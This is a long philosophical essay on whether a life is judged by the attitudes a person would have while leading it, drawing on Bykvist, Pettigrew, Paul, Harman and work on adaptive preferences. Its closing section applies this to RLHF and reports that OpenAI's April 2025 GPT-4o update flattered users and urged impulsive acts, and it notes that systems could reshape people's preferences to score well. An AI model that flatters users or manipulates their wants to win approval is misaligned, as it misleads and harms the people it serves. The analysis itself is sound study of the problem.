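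This shows that people shouldn't choose a dessert by asking which one they will prefer afterwards, but it isn't quite a counterexample to Bykvist's second principle, because that principle concerns whole lives. A diner enjoying his sorbet would like to have the ice cream, but he presumably wouldn't want to have taken the other pill and be eating ice cream he hated. The surgeon's case is a better test because her attitudes already reflect how she would feel.

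### Bykvist's proposal

To compare two lives, Bykvist asks what attitude the person would have to each while leading it. One life is better for her than another if she would favour it more or disfavour it less. Favouring ranks above neutrality, and neutrality above disfavouring. A life is good for her if she would favour it, bad if she would disfavour it and neutral if she would be neutral towards it. These attitudes are the entries on the diagonal of the grid, so Bykvist is a same-world subjectivist about whole lives.

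Bykvist simplifies the problem by assuming that the person has each attitude with the same strength throughout her life, and that the lives last equally long. She has an attitude towards each life in the grid as a whole. He also assumes that the theorist has already excluded any attitudes that shouldn't count, for example because they are irrational or not autonomous. He acknowledges that the proposal doesn't solve the problem of attitudes that conflict over time.

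Within these limits, the diagonal could still seem to leave out regret. Suppose a person would rate her own life 5 whichever of two lives she led. In the first life she would rate the second 2, and in the second she would rate the first 10. The diagonal entries are equal, but in the second life she would wish she had led the first, and this regret could seem to make the second life worse.

Bykvist replies that the ratings concern whole lives, so they already reflect any regret she would feel, and counting it separately would count it twice. This is convincing if regret is an unpleasant feeling. Some people will think that missing a life she would have thought better is bad for her even if she never dwells on it, but Bykvist answers that the absence of a good is not itself bad.

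He also shows that a separate penalty for regret can have strange effects. Suppose a person would rate life A 0 and life B 20, whichever of the two she led. B is clearly better for her. Now suppose there is a third life, C, which she would rate 0 while leading A and 100 while leading B. If we subtract her regret, measured as the gap between her ratings of her own life and the best alternative, A comes to 0 − 20 = −20 and B comes to 20 − 80 = −60. A is now better for her than B, only because in B she would long for C, which may not even be possible for her.

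Bykvist also rejects rating a life by the average of the attitudes the person would have to it in all the available worlds. For the woman who would detest one life and love the other, both lives would average zero. The hatred she would feel for the second life while leading the first would count against the second, even though she would not hate it if she led it.

### What is valuable about a satisfied preference?

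In a footnote, Bykvist connects the choice between the object view and the combination view with a disagreement between Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996). In *Value Based on Preferences*, they discuss preference utilitarianism, which bases intrinsic value on people's preferences. Österberg defends the combination view, on which the satisfaction of a preference has value, and Rabinowicz defends the object view. They are discussing what is valuable in general rather than what is good for a particular person.

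As van Roojen (1996) explains, Österberg and Rabinowicz trace their disagreement to different pictures of the ideal utilitarian. Österberg's interpretation suits a spectator, who stands back from her own concerns and sees other people getting what they want. Rabinowicz's suits a participant, who takes on other people's preferences as her own and so values what they prefer, not the fact that a preference has been satisfied.

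Like any combination view, Österberg's leans towards same-world subjectivism. If Clara marries, her rating of 7 for single life contributes nothing, because she isn't single.

Rabinowicz's object view doesn't determine which row to use. He can't count every possible attitude towards a life, because an equally strong possible dislike would cancel out each possible liking. Bykvist makes this point and notes a similar argument in the joint paper. He also reports that Rabinowicz relies on preferences in the actual world, with "actual" always referring to our world. Applied to one person's well-being, this is the stable form of actual-world subjectivism.

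One can accept either interpretation without taking these positions. Bykvist himself assigns value to the objects of attitudes and uses the diagonal. Someone who agrees with Österberg must also decide whether frustrated attitudes count against a life. If they do, each of Clara's lives totals 4 − 7 = −3, so both are bad for her even though she would favour either while leading it. Subtracting frustrated attitudes gives absurd results when a person likes many lives. If Clara rated three lives 10, 9 and 8 and led the first, her total would be 10 − 9 − 8 = −7, and the life she loved most would be bad for her because she would also have enjoyed the others.

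In a short Swedish version of the paper, Rabinowicz (1996) says that he and Österberg tried to clarify their disagreement, not to resolve it. The original paper's reviewers for BEARS, an online review service, found neither interpretation plausible.

### Comparing the strength of attitudes

As with Mira, the same-world verdict on Clara assumes that she uses the same scale in both lives. Some comparisons don't require this. The philosopher would favour his life in Sweden and be neutral about his life in Oxford, so the life in Sweden is better for him however strongly he would favour it. But when a person would favour both lives, a same-world subjectivist has to compare how strongly the person would favour each.

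Bykvist points out that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they say that one person loves his wife more than another loves his. He also suggests measuring how strongly someone favours a thing by how far she prefers it to something she is neutral about. The theorist would then compare the gap between two of Clara's attitudes as a wife with the gap between two of her attitudes while single, which is as difficult as comparing the strength of preferences in different worlds.

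Pettigrew starts from a standard way to measure attitudes by the risks people will take. The outcome a person likes least gets the value 0, and the one she likes most gets 1. If she is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, that outcome gets 0.6. But the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is with temperature scales. The method puts Clara's attitudes as a wife on one scale and her attitudes as a single woman on another, but provides no way to convert between them.

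We could assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad for them and everyone's best outcome equally good. Pettigrew objects that people could then make things better for themselves by imagining something terrible. Suppose that on some underlying scale a man's worst outcome is −10, his best is 10 and an ice cream is 2. The ice cream is 12/20, or 0.6, of the way from worst to best. If he imagines a new worst outcome at −30, the ice cream is 32/40, or 0.8, of the way up, although he likes ice cream no more than before.

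The economist John Harsanyi proposed relying on empathy. Mira could ask whether she would rather be her present self in the city or her future self on the farm, each with the tastes she would have there. This method is reasonable for small changes but least reliable when the other self is very different.

A person might instead look for attitudes that don't change. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, but she may like chocolate ice cream as much as she does now. Pettigrew thinks this doesn't give her a fixed point, because she can't eat the ice cream without also having some career, and her attitude to each career will have changed. At most, her preference for chocolate over vanilla stays equally strong when the rest of her life is the same.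 This fixes the size of a unit on her two scales, but all the values on one scale could still be shifted up by the same amount.

Pettigrew's solution is for Mira to compare a change in her attitude with a gap between attitudes she already has. Suppose she rates life in her present flat 6 and life in a noisier flat 4. If she judges that moving to the farm would lower her opinion of life in the noisier flat by as much as the gap between those two ratings, she would rate it 2 once on the farm. Two such judgements, about suitably different lives, are enough to align the scales.

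Bykvist's grid allows a simpler solution. He gives the value zero to lives the person is neutral about, so his scale has a natural zero in each world. If a same-world subjectivist can also find a difference in value that stays the same across worlds, such as how much the person prefers chocolate to vanilla, she has both a zero and a unit and can compare the diagonal entries. Comparisons will often be rough, because it may be hard to say what it is to be neutral about a whole life, and the ice cream may matter less to someone with a new vocation. A rough comparison is enough when a person would love one life and barely like the other, but it can't show that Clara's two lives are exactly equal.

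### Paul on transformative experience

Even if the attitudes are comparable, Mira may be unable to find out what attitudes she would have. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* made this problem well known. Some experiences, like the first kiss in Sobel's example, teach people things they couldn't learn any other way. Some also change what people care about most, and having a first child may do both.

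In standard decision theory, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by its probability and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't do this in the usual way, because she can't know what being a parent would be like for her and so can't assign it a value. Having a child may also greatly change what she values. Paul suggests that she could instead choose based on whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become.

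If Paul is right, people often can't use same-world subjectivism to make their largest decisions. The theory could still be true, because a life might be better for someone even if she couldn't have known this beforehand. Actual-world subjectivists have a similar problem. They can use the person's present rating of parenthood, but if she can't accurately imagine being a parent, she may not be rating parenthood as it really is. Sobel required that people be informed for this reason.

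A decision theorist can reply, as with the first kiss, that the person choosing need only estimate her future attitudes. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she would rate parenthood 9 or 3, and is sure that she would rate a childless life 5. The expected rating of parenthood is 6, so having a child has the higher expected value for her. Paul thinks that someone who relied on other people's reports to make this estimate would not be choosing authentically, from her own point of view. This may be a reason not to choose by statistics alone, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. The wish to find out what parenthood is like, which Paul suggests as a basis for choosing, could be a good reason to have a child, but it doesn't settle which life would be better for the person choosing.

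### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew began his book while trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that his values might change if he did. He treats a person as a collection of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of them all. For each option, he takes the value that each self in the resulting world would give that world, multiplies it by that self's weight and adds the results. If the person is unsure which world an option would lead to, she averages the totals for the possible worlds, weighting each by the probability she now assigns to it.

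In symbols, suppose that in world w the person has selves 1 to n, that self i values w at uᵢ(w), and that its weight is aᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the value of w for the purpose of the decision is

a₁u₁(w) + a₂u₂(w) + … + aₙuₙ(w).

Aneri's present self values conservation work at 5 and police work at 3. If she becomes a conservation officer, her values won't change. If she joins the police, she will come to value police work at 10. If we leave out her past selves and give her present self a weight of a and her future self a weight of 1 − a, conservation work comes to 5 and police work to 3a + 10(1 − a), or 10 − 7a. She should join the police if a is less than 5/7.

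The same method gives Mira's city life a value of 6, because she rates it 6 now and would go on doing so. Farm life gets 2a + 8(1 − a), or 8 − 6a, where a is her present self's weight, so she should move if a is less than 1/3. If a is 0, she goes by the ratings she would give each life while leading it, as a same-world subjectivist would. If a is 1, she goes by her present ratings alone. Pettigrew's rule allows her to choose any weight in between.

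The rule can also break Clara's tie. Suppose that before she chooses she is single, and already rates married life 7 and single life 4. Single life then scores 4, and married life scores 7a + 4(1 − a), or 4 + 3a, which is higher if her present self has any weight. So by this rule she should marry, even though she will then prefer to be single. Pettigrew accepts results like this. He thinks a decision rule is paradoxical if people who follow it come to think they chose wrongly, but not if they only come to prefer the world they would otherwise have had.

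Pettigrew, like Dorsey in his account of self-interested reasons, asks what a person should choose, not how well off she would be. A same-world subjectivist about well-being can therefore accept his rule and hold that Mira may reasonably give some weight to what she cares about now, even if that makes her worse off. This would explain why people's intuitions about Mira conflict more than their intuitions about pineapple.

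### Setting the weights

The answers depend heavily on the weights. Suppose Mira would farm for forty years, and gives equal weight to her present self and to her self in each of those years. Farm life then scores (2 + 40 × 8)/41, or about 7.9, so her present attitudes hardly matter. They can affect the decision only if she gives her present self much more weight than she gives any later self.

Pettigrew thinks this can be reasonable. Following Derek Parfit, he lets the weight of another self depend on how closely the present self is connected to it, for example by shared memories, beliefs and values. He also gives weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit the present one. Mira would share fewer values with her future self on the farm than with her future self in the city, so she could give the farm self less weight. If Mira gave her present self a weight of 0.3, farm life would come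 to 6.2 and she should move. If she gave it 0.5, farm life would come to 5 and she should stay.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that this extra weight helps people stay true to their values and guards against alienation. But it also means that the more a choice would change Mira, the less the attitudes of the person living with the result would count. The farmer could complain that Mira ignored her for being different, even though the farmer would have to live on the farm for decades.

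If Mira stays in the city, however, there will never be a farmer to complain. *The Varieties of Prudence* (Gubler 2024) discusses the idea that momentous choices create a version of the non-identity problem within one life. The original problem concerns choices that determine who will exist. If parents delay having a child, they will have a different child, so it is hard to say that either choice is worse for anyone. But Mira would be the same woman on the farm, however much she changed, so we can still ask which life would be better for her, and the absence of a complaint doesn't settle the answer.

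Burri mainly objects that Pettigrew's rule gives people little guidance. She discusses his example of Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make the commitment, and giving more weight to his present self supports this. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer to give to charity when she retires. With the same weights, she should commit the money to portraits.

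Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her future self more weight because that self's values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since he gives no complete list of what makes weights reasonable, and rationality requires little beyond their adding up to 1. Someone could therefore use the theory to justify either decision. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

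The objection is more serious if the weighted sum is supposed to measure well-being. Mira may plausibly decide how much to defer to the person she would become, but it is much less plausible that she could make farm life better for herself by deciding to give that person's attitudes more weight. A same-world subjectivist avoids this problem by judging farm life only by the attitudes Mira would have while farming, but then cannot discount those attitudes for being unlike her present ones.

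## Whether it matters how the new attitude came about

Same-world subjectivists judge a life by the attitudes the person would have while leading it, however she came to have them. Mira would come to love the farm by farming, and Sobel would come to love pineapple by eating it. But people can also acquire attitudes from a drug, surgery or never having had a choice, and it is less clear that getting what they then want is good for them.

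### Faith and the pill

In a case of Dorsey's that Yu discusses, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She will become one if she takes her last remaining set of tests. She could instead take a pill that permanently changes what she wants. Yu assumes that Faith currently has no desire to be a pilot, and that the pill would replace her desire to be an astronaut with an equally strong desire for the job she already has. If both desires have a strength of 5, her grid looks like this.

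| | Astronaut's life | Pilot's life |
|---|---|---|
| Faith's attitudes if she takes the tests | 5 | 0 |
| Faith's attitudes if she takes the pill | 0 | 5 |

The diagonal entries are equal, so same-world subjectivism seems to imply that Faith would be equally well off either way and should be neutral, as far as her own interests go. Yet intuitively she should take the tests. Taking them gets her what she has been working towards, while the pill only stops her wanting it.

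Dorsey holds that self-interested reasons depend on present wants. His view avoids neutrality, because Faith now wants only the astronaut's job. He calls changing what will be good for her "aprudent", meaning that self-interest counts neither for it nor against it. Yu replies with the case of someone who wants to be a violinist but has no talent for music. This person would be poor and think little of herself if she tried, but happy and comfortable as an engineer. She does seem to have a self-interested reason to want to be an engineer instead.

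Yu's own solution is that Faith has other desires, which are easy to overlook because the description of the case leaves them out. A lifelong Red Sox fan wants the team to win and also wants to go on caring whether it does. Faith probably feels the same about her ambition. People also tend to dislike having their minds changed by artificial means. Someone who came to love classical music wouldn't be troubled if her friends had influenced her, but she might be if she learned that a drug had. And most people want their lives to be meaningful. On Antti Kauppinen's account, which Yu accepts, a meaningful life is one in which a person sets goals, works towards them and succeeds, so Faith's life is less meaningful if she gives up at the last minute for no apparent reason.

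Any one of these desires would break the tie. Suppose Faith has a desire of strength 3 to keep her ambition. If she takes the tests, she satisfies both her ambition and this desire, so she scores 5 + 3 = 8. If she takes the pill, she satisfies her new desire to be a pilot but frustrates her desire to keep her ambition, so she scores 5 − 3 = 2.

The pill might also give Faith a desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition. Yu says that the pill would then be worth 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. But Yu subtracts 3 for the frustration of Faith's desire to keep her ambition, and nothing for the frustration of the ambition itself. That makes sense if she still wants to keep the ambition after taking the pill, and so is torn about losing it. If the pill removes both the ambition and the desire to keep it, a theorist should treat them alike. If neither counts once she has lost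 it, the pill is worth 5 + 3 = 8, and the tie returns. If both count, the pill is worth 5 + 3 − 5 − 3 = 0, but then the original case was never a tie, because Faith's lost ambition already counted against the pill.

The desire for a meaningful life is more useful to a same-world subjectivist, since Faith would presumably keep it whatever she did. After taking the pill, she could enjoy her job but still want a meaningful life, and have less of what she wanted. This is a good answer for a realistic version of Faith.

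Yu accepts that Faith should be neutral if she has no such desires, and compares her to a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could be made to want vanilla just as much and get that instead. Neutrality seems right for the child. Yu also accepts neutrality for Faith if the pill's new desires are strong enough to make up for everything the pill frustrates, though she might still have reason, out of self-respect, to take her commitments seriously.

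### The desire machine

A more thorough intervention would leave no such desires behind. *The Desire Machine* describes a device that performs minor neurosurgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. It is the reverse of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they like while nothing they care about takes place. People in the desire machine live in the real world and actually get what they want, but they lose any motivation to change things and become lethargic.

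Suppose a woman wants ten things, each with a strength of 1, and gets six of them. On a theory like Heathwood's, which subtracts frustrated desires from satisfied ones, she scores 6 − 4 = 2. After the surgery she wants all ten matters to turn out however they do, so she scores 10. If her lethargy means only three of them turn out as she used to want, she still scores 10. The subjectivist also cannot appeal to a desire for a meaningful life or an unaltered mind, because the woman now wants exactly the life and mind she has.

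The machine is a problem for same-world subjectivists in particular, because they judge each life by the attitudes that come with it. The paper builds up to the machine from a simpler case. If someone could form a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, woodworking seems the better choice because she is more likely to get it. But if desires are better for being easy to satisfy, the best ones are those that events have already satisfied. The alternative is to judge a change by the desires a person has before it. But then nearly every change looks like a mistake, since someone who stops wanting a thing will usually stop trying to get it. On this view, adults should never have given up their childhood desires.

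Rawls objected to theories that allow this sort of trade. According to *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, he was troubled by verdicts like the one that Richard Arneson should take a pill to make him want things like mindless work and television. Rawls thought these theories would turn us into "bare persons", who would abandon any attachment or loyalty to get more satisfaction overall.

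A subjectivist could accept that life in the machine is good for the woman but deny that it is admirable, as some do with the man who counts blades of grass. This response is more reasonable than it first appears, because much of what repels people about the machine is the kind of person she becomes. She would want every injustice to happen, for example, which makes her morally worse whether or not it makes her worse off. But even if we imagine her indifferent to injustice and merely pleased with whatever happens to her, it is still hard to believe that surgeons could give her the best possible life without improving anything except her opinion of it.

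*The Desire Machine* proposes to solve the problem by giving up pure subjectivism. It argues that a desire is fitting when its object is desirable, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous and belief is fitting when its object is true. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to a person's well-being. A desire for things to stay as they are, whatever they are, isn't very fitting, so satisfying many such desires adds little.

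This is still a same-world theory, because it starts with what the person wants in the world where she gets it. It also respects the alienation constraint. Henry gains nothing from his knowledge of insects because he doesn't desire it, however fitting that desire would be. The standard of fit can vary between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food. But the standard doesn't come from the person's own attitudes, and the paper acknowledges that this departs from pure subjectivism. Anyone who thinks that nothing about grass-counting makes it unfitting to love will reject the solution.

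### Attitudes fitted to oppression

Hardship can have some of the same effects as the imagined desire machine. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what the person can get. He points out that it is hard to justify leaving the fox without grapes by saying that he doesn't want any, when the only reason he doesn't want them is that he expected to go without. Philosophers worry most about people who have adapted to poverty or oppression.

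Nora is the woman discussed earlier who has grown up with no say over her own life and has no wish for independence. Suppose she would rate two lives as follows.

| | Dependent life | Independent life |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's attitudes if dependent | 6 | 1 |
| Nora's attitudes if independent | −4 | 8 |

If Nora is in fact dependent, an actual-world subjectivist concludes that dependence is much better for her, because she rates it 6 and independence 1. A same-world subjectivist compares that 6 with the 8 she would give independence if she were independent, and concludes that independence would be better for her. But if her upbringing had taught her to rate the dependent life 9, the same-world subjectivist would have to say that dependence was better for her. On this view, the more fully people adapt to dependence, the less reason there is to free them for their own sakes.

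This is why many subjectivists idealise. If the only attitudes that count are those Nora would have under better conditions, such as full information or autonomy, her contentment no longer settles what is good for her. But information may not be enough. Nora may know how independent women live and still think such a life is unbecoming. Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, points out that some of the attitudes theorists want to correct are evaluative, and that these are hard to correct while respecting the person's authority about her own good.

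Lemaire concludes instead that adaptive preferences are a reason not to idealise, whether the ideal is autonomy or anything else. His stringent actualism, set out in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2016), suggests how one might argue for this. Suppose Nora is proud of her cooking and devoted to her sisters, and cares about these things partly because so little else was open to her. If a theorist disregards these attitudes, he has to say that Nora, who already has little, has even less. This violates what Lemaire calls the No-Rejection requirement, that whatever matters to a person is good for her. If the theorist replaces Nora's attitudes with those of an autonomous Nora, he credits her with goods she doesn't care about, which violates the corresponding No-Alienation requirement.

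Same-world subjectivists can agree with Lemaire that Nora's good isn't limited to what she has adapted to wanting, since independence would be good for her in the world where she valued it at 8. They can do so without denying that her cooking is good for her now.

This is a good reply to the complaint that subjectivists can't see what Nora is missing, but the reply doesn't help if she rates her dependent life 9. In that case, a subjectivist could say that oppressing her is unjust even if it isn't bad for her, and could doubt that many people adapt so completely. Both points are sensible, but many people will still think that something has gone wrong for Nora herself.

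Adaptation itself is hard to blame. The man who came to be content with his height had also adapted to what he couldn't change, and this seemed to do him good. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), Dorsey goes further and calls them a red herring. He thinks that when such a preference is a problem, something other than the adaptation explains why.

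In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2017) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and objectionable from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences like those Paul discusses, such as falling in love (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*). Once such an experience has left someone with an adaptive preference, what she now prefers can be better for her than the alternatives. But from her standpoint before the experience, a different one that didn't lead her to adapt might have been better for her. Terlazzo thinks both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

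A same-world subjectivist can explain how someone can criticise the way Nora came to her preferences without urging her to abandon them. At eighteen, Nora could become independent and grow into a woman who rates her life 8, which is better than the 6 she would give the life she settled into. At sixty, she could leave her home and family for an independence that she would by then rate only 3. It may therefore be better for her to stay, although it would have been better never to have settled into that life.

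### Being glad afterwards

Nora at sixty might be sincerely glad that her life went as it did, and Faith would be glad to have taken the pill. Pettigrew rejects any argument from being glad afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, thinks that such reasoning is often good. She was deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or see a film, and realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked. Working was the better choice, which was why she should do it and why she would be glad, so her future gladness was good evidence about what to do.

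A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child could reason in the same way. She can correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had not waited. Harman thinks that this prediction gives her no good reason to conceive now. In Harman's view, the mother could later see clearly how hard her life had become, and that waiting would have been better in many ways, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child.

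The argument from gladness seems to need a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if someone can reasonably predict that she will later reasonably prefer something and be in no worse a position to judge it, she should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. The mother loves a particular child, while the girl has no child to love yet, so the preference can be reasonable for the mother and unreasonable for the girl.

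Harman applies this to deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured their deafness in infancy. She thinks their preference is reasonable, because deafness has helped to make them who they are, but that it doesn't show that parents should leave a baby's deafness uncured. Her further claim that being deaf is worse for people is controversial, as she acknowledges, but her point about preferences doesn't depend on it. That point applies to Nora too. A critic of Nora's upbringing can deny that her gladness about the life she has had shows it was the better one, without calling her irrational for being glad.

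Harman also argues that the fourteen-year-old can go wrong, even though if she waits she will love a different child and be glad of that instead. One of the two lives would still go much better for her. Same-world subjectivists can agree. Suppose the girl would rate her life 5 if she had a child now and 8 if she waited. Whichever she did, she might rate the other life at only 2. She would then be glad either way, but waiting would be better for her, by 8 to 5.

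Nor should someone choose an option just because it would make her gladder. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child so much that she couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. If she stops at four, she will be only mildly glad she did. A same-world subjectivist can avoid recommending a fifth child by counting how much Mary would favour each life as a life for herself, rather than how much she would prefer it to the alternative. He must also keep her love for the child from raising her rating of the life with five children too far, much as a full-information theorist must exclude a woman's wish to nurse her brother.

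For Harman, future gladness is only evidence, and other facts can defeat it. If a drug would warp a person's view of the world so that she made terrible choices and was happy with them, her happiness would be no reason to take it. But as Harman notes, desire-satisfaction theorists think that satisfied desires make an action one that a person should perform. If Faith's fondness for her job were only evidence of how good the job was for her, the pill would undermine that evidence. On the same-world view, her fondness makes the job good for her, so a subjectivist who wants to disregard it has to change the theory, not just show that the pill makes her an unreliable judge.

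### Restricting which attitudes count

A simple change would be to ignore any attitude that the option itself causes. Faith's new fondness for her job would then not count, and the astronaut's life would be better for her by 5 to 0. But Sobel's love of pineapple would not count either, because eating it causes him to love it, and farm life would be worth at most the 2 that Mira gives it now. The only attitudes left would be those a person would have whichever option she chose. She has these in every world she is choosing between, so it would make no difference which world's attitudes count, and the theory would still be subjectivist but would keep nothing distinctive of the same-world view.

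A subjectivist could instead exclude only attitudes that don't come from acquaintance with the thing itself. Sobel likes pineapple in response to its taste, but the pill makes Faith like her job without teaching her anything about it. With this restriction, the same-world view still applies to pineapple and to Mira. The restriction is also compatible with subjectivism, because it concerns how attitudes arise, not which objects deserve them. But it excludes too much. A depressed man who takes medication may begin to enjoy his friends again without learning anything new about them, and his enjoyment is surely good for him. One could reply that the medication restores his ability to respond to his friends, whereas Faith's pill interferes with her ability to respond to her job. But that reply requires a view about what counts as a healthy response, and it is hard to see how the man's own attitudes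 could supply it, since he may not have wanted to get better while he was depressed.

Another proposal is that a new attitude counts only if the person would have endorsed acquiring it beforehand. Faith would not endorse the change, at least if she has the desires Yu attributes to her. This theory is subjectivist, because the restriction comes from the person's own attitudes. It is also still a same-world theory, strictly speaking, since Faith has her earlier attitudes whether or not she goes on to take the pill. In practice, though, a person's earlier attitudes can prevent her later ones from counting. Mira doesn't want to become someone who loves farming, so the 8 she would give farm life no longer counts. Nora at eighteen may have no wish to become a woman who values independence, in which case the theory leaves in place the attitudes that most worried people. And a lazy man might happily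 endorse going into the desire machine, so the restriction would not rule out the attitudes it gives him.

*The Desire Machine* considers a subtler version that requires new desires to be a coherent extension of the old ones. A person's desires are more coherent if, for example, she wants the means to her ends and doesn't want things she wishes she didn't want. This requirement rules out the surgery, which changes desires too abruptly. But it also rules out growing up, since few adults have desires that coherently extend the ones they had at five. The paper also objects that coherence might explain why someone shouldn't enter the machine without implying that people in it are worse off.

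Bruckner would instead let a person judge her current preferences, and trust those she endorses on reflection. He recognises that this needs refining, because people can reflectively endorse irrational preferences. Letting people like Nora judge for themselves is more respectful than letting their earlier selves veto their preferences, but Faith might also endorse her new preference after taking the pill.

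The remaining proposal requires attitudes to have an autonomous history. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because it works by covert influence, which can explain a person's preference only if she is unaware of it. The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. Colburn's claim is about autonomy, but a theorist of well-being could add that only autonomous attitudes make things good for people. The theory would still be a same-world theory, because the relevant history would be the person's history in the world of the option. It would also still be subjectivist under Lin's formula, because an autonomous history could be one of the conditions under which a person must have her attitudes.

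This restriction works better for Nora than for Faith. Nora may not know why she looks down on independence, and the same could be true of someone whose tastes an advertiser or an AI system had quietly shaped. But Faith would know what the pill did, and a person could enter the desire machine after reading a full description of it. To exclude them, a theorist needs a more demanding idea of autonomy. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo 2016) offers one that places requirements on the options a person has, not on what she prefers. Terlazzo's aim is to criticise injustice without disrespecting the people who have adapted to it. Using her idea as a condition on well-being would make the theory less subjectivist, because a theorist would have to say which options a person ought to have, whatever she thinks of them. It also wouldn't exclude Faith, because she has an excellent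 alternative to the pill.

Any strict requirement of this kind has implausible results. Nobody's earliest attitudes have an autonomous history, so nothing would be good for the newborn infants that Lin uses to test theories of welfare. Nora would also get no benefit from her cooking or her sisters, the result that Lemaire's No-Rejection requirement rules out. A theorist could give less weight to non-autonomous attitudes instead of ignoring them, but would then have to say how much less.

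A same-world subjectivist could also keep the theory as it is and explain the intuition about Faith as an intuition about what she should choose. Pettigrew's weighted sum gives this result. If Faith's present self has a weight of a, the astronaut's life scores 5 and the pilot's life scores 5(1 − a), so she should take the tests if her present attitudes have any weight. *The Desire Machine* resists separating what a person should do for her own sake from what would make her better off, but anyone who already accepts the separation for Mira has no special reason to reject it for Faith.

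This explanation works only for people who already have ambitions when they choose. Suppose parents put their daughter into the desire machine at birth. She has no earlier ambitions to betray, and she gets everything she wants. Without some restriction on which attitudes count, a same-world subjectivist has to say that her life is going extremely well.

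## Present, informed and later preferences in preference-learning systems

The desire machine is hypothetical, but many AI systems affect what people want, and developers train some of them on signs of what people want. Such a system could score well by giving people what they already prefer, by giving them what they would prefer if they knew more, or by changing their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Developers therefore have to decide which attitudes count, as subjectivists do. They may do this without noticing, by choosing whom to ask and when.

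### What a reward model records

Preference learning means training an AI system on people's choices, ratings or comparisons so that it pursues what they seem to want. The most prominent method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model writes two or more responses to the same request, and a person picks the one she thinks is best. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a score that predicts how people would choose. They then train the language model further to make high-scoring responses more likely.

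To fit the scores, the developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. According to Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption is that the probability of someone's choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected value for her. For two responses, A and B, with scores r(A) and r(B), this gives

P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

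where β measures how reliably she picks the one she values more. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, someone with a β of 1 picks A about 73 per cent of the time. With a β of 0 she might as well toss a coin, and with a β of 3 she picks A about 95 per cent of the time. The developers look for the scores that make the choices they observed as probable as possible.

This formula uses only the difference between the scores. If the developers added 10 to every score, the model would predict the same choices, so comparisons alone can't show whether a person likes both options or dislikes both. If developers collected comparisons from Mira in the city and again on the farm, they would learn which life she prefers in each place, but they couldn't make the comparison a same-world subjectivist needs, between the 6 and the 8.

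The people who make the comparisons are also seldom the people the system will serve. As Tan and colleagues point out, developers usually ask annotators how well a response meets some standard, such as following the instructions or avoiding harm. An annotator can judge that a breakfast recipe is clear and accurate without wanting to eat it. Developers also pool many annotators' judgements. A typical reward model therefore records what a group of strangers thought of some text when they read it, rather than anyone's attitudes towards her own life.

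Users' own feedback is closer to what subjectivists care about, because users live with the advice they get. But they usually give this feedback right after reading a response, before they have acted on it. If Mira asks a chatbot whether to move to a farm and gives its answer a thumbs-up, she is approving of the answer rather than life on the farm, and she is judging it as someone who lives in the city.

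### Immediate approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

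OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, so nobody can tell from the episode how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

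Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The problem wasn't confined to one reward signal, because OpenAI had also used people's early approval to check the result, and this check had the same weakness as the training.

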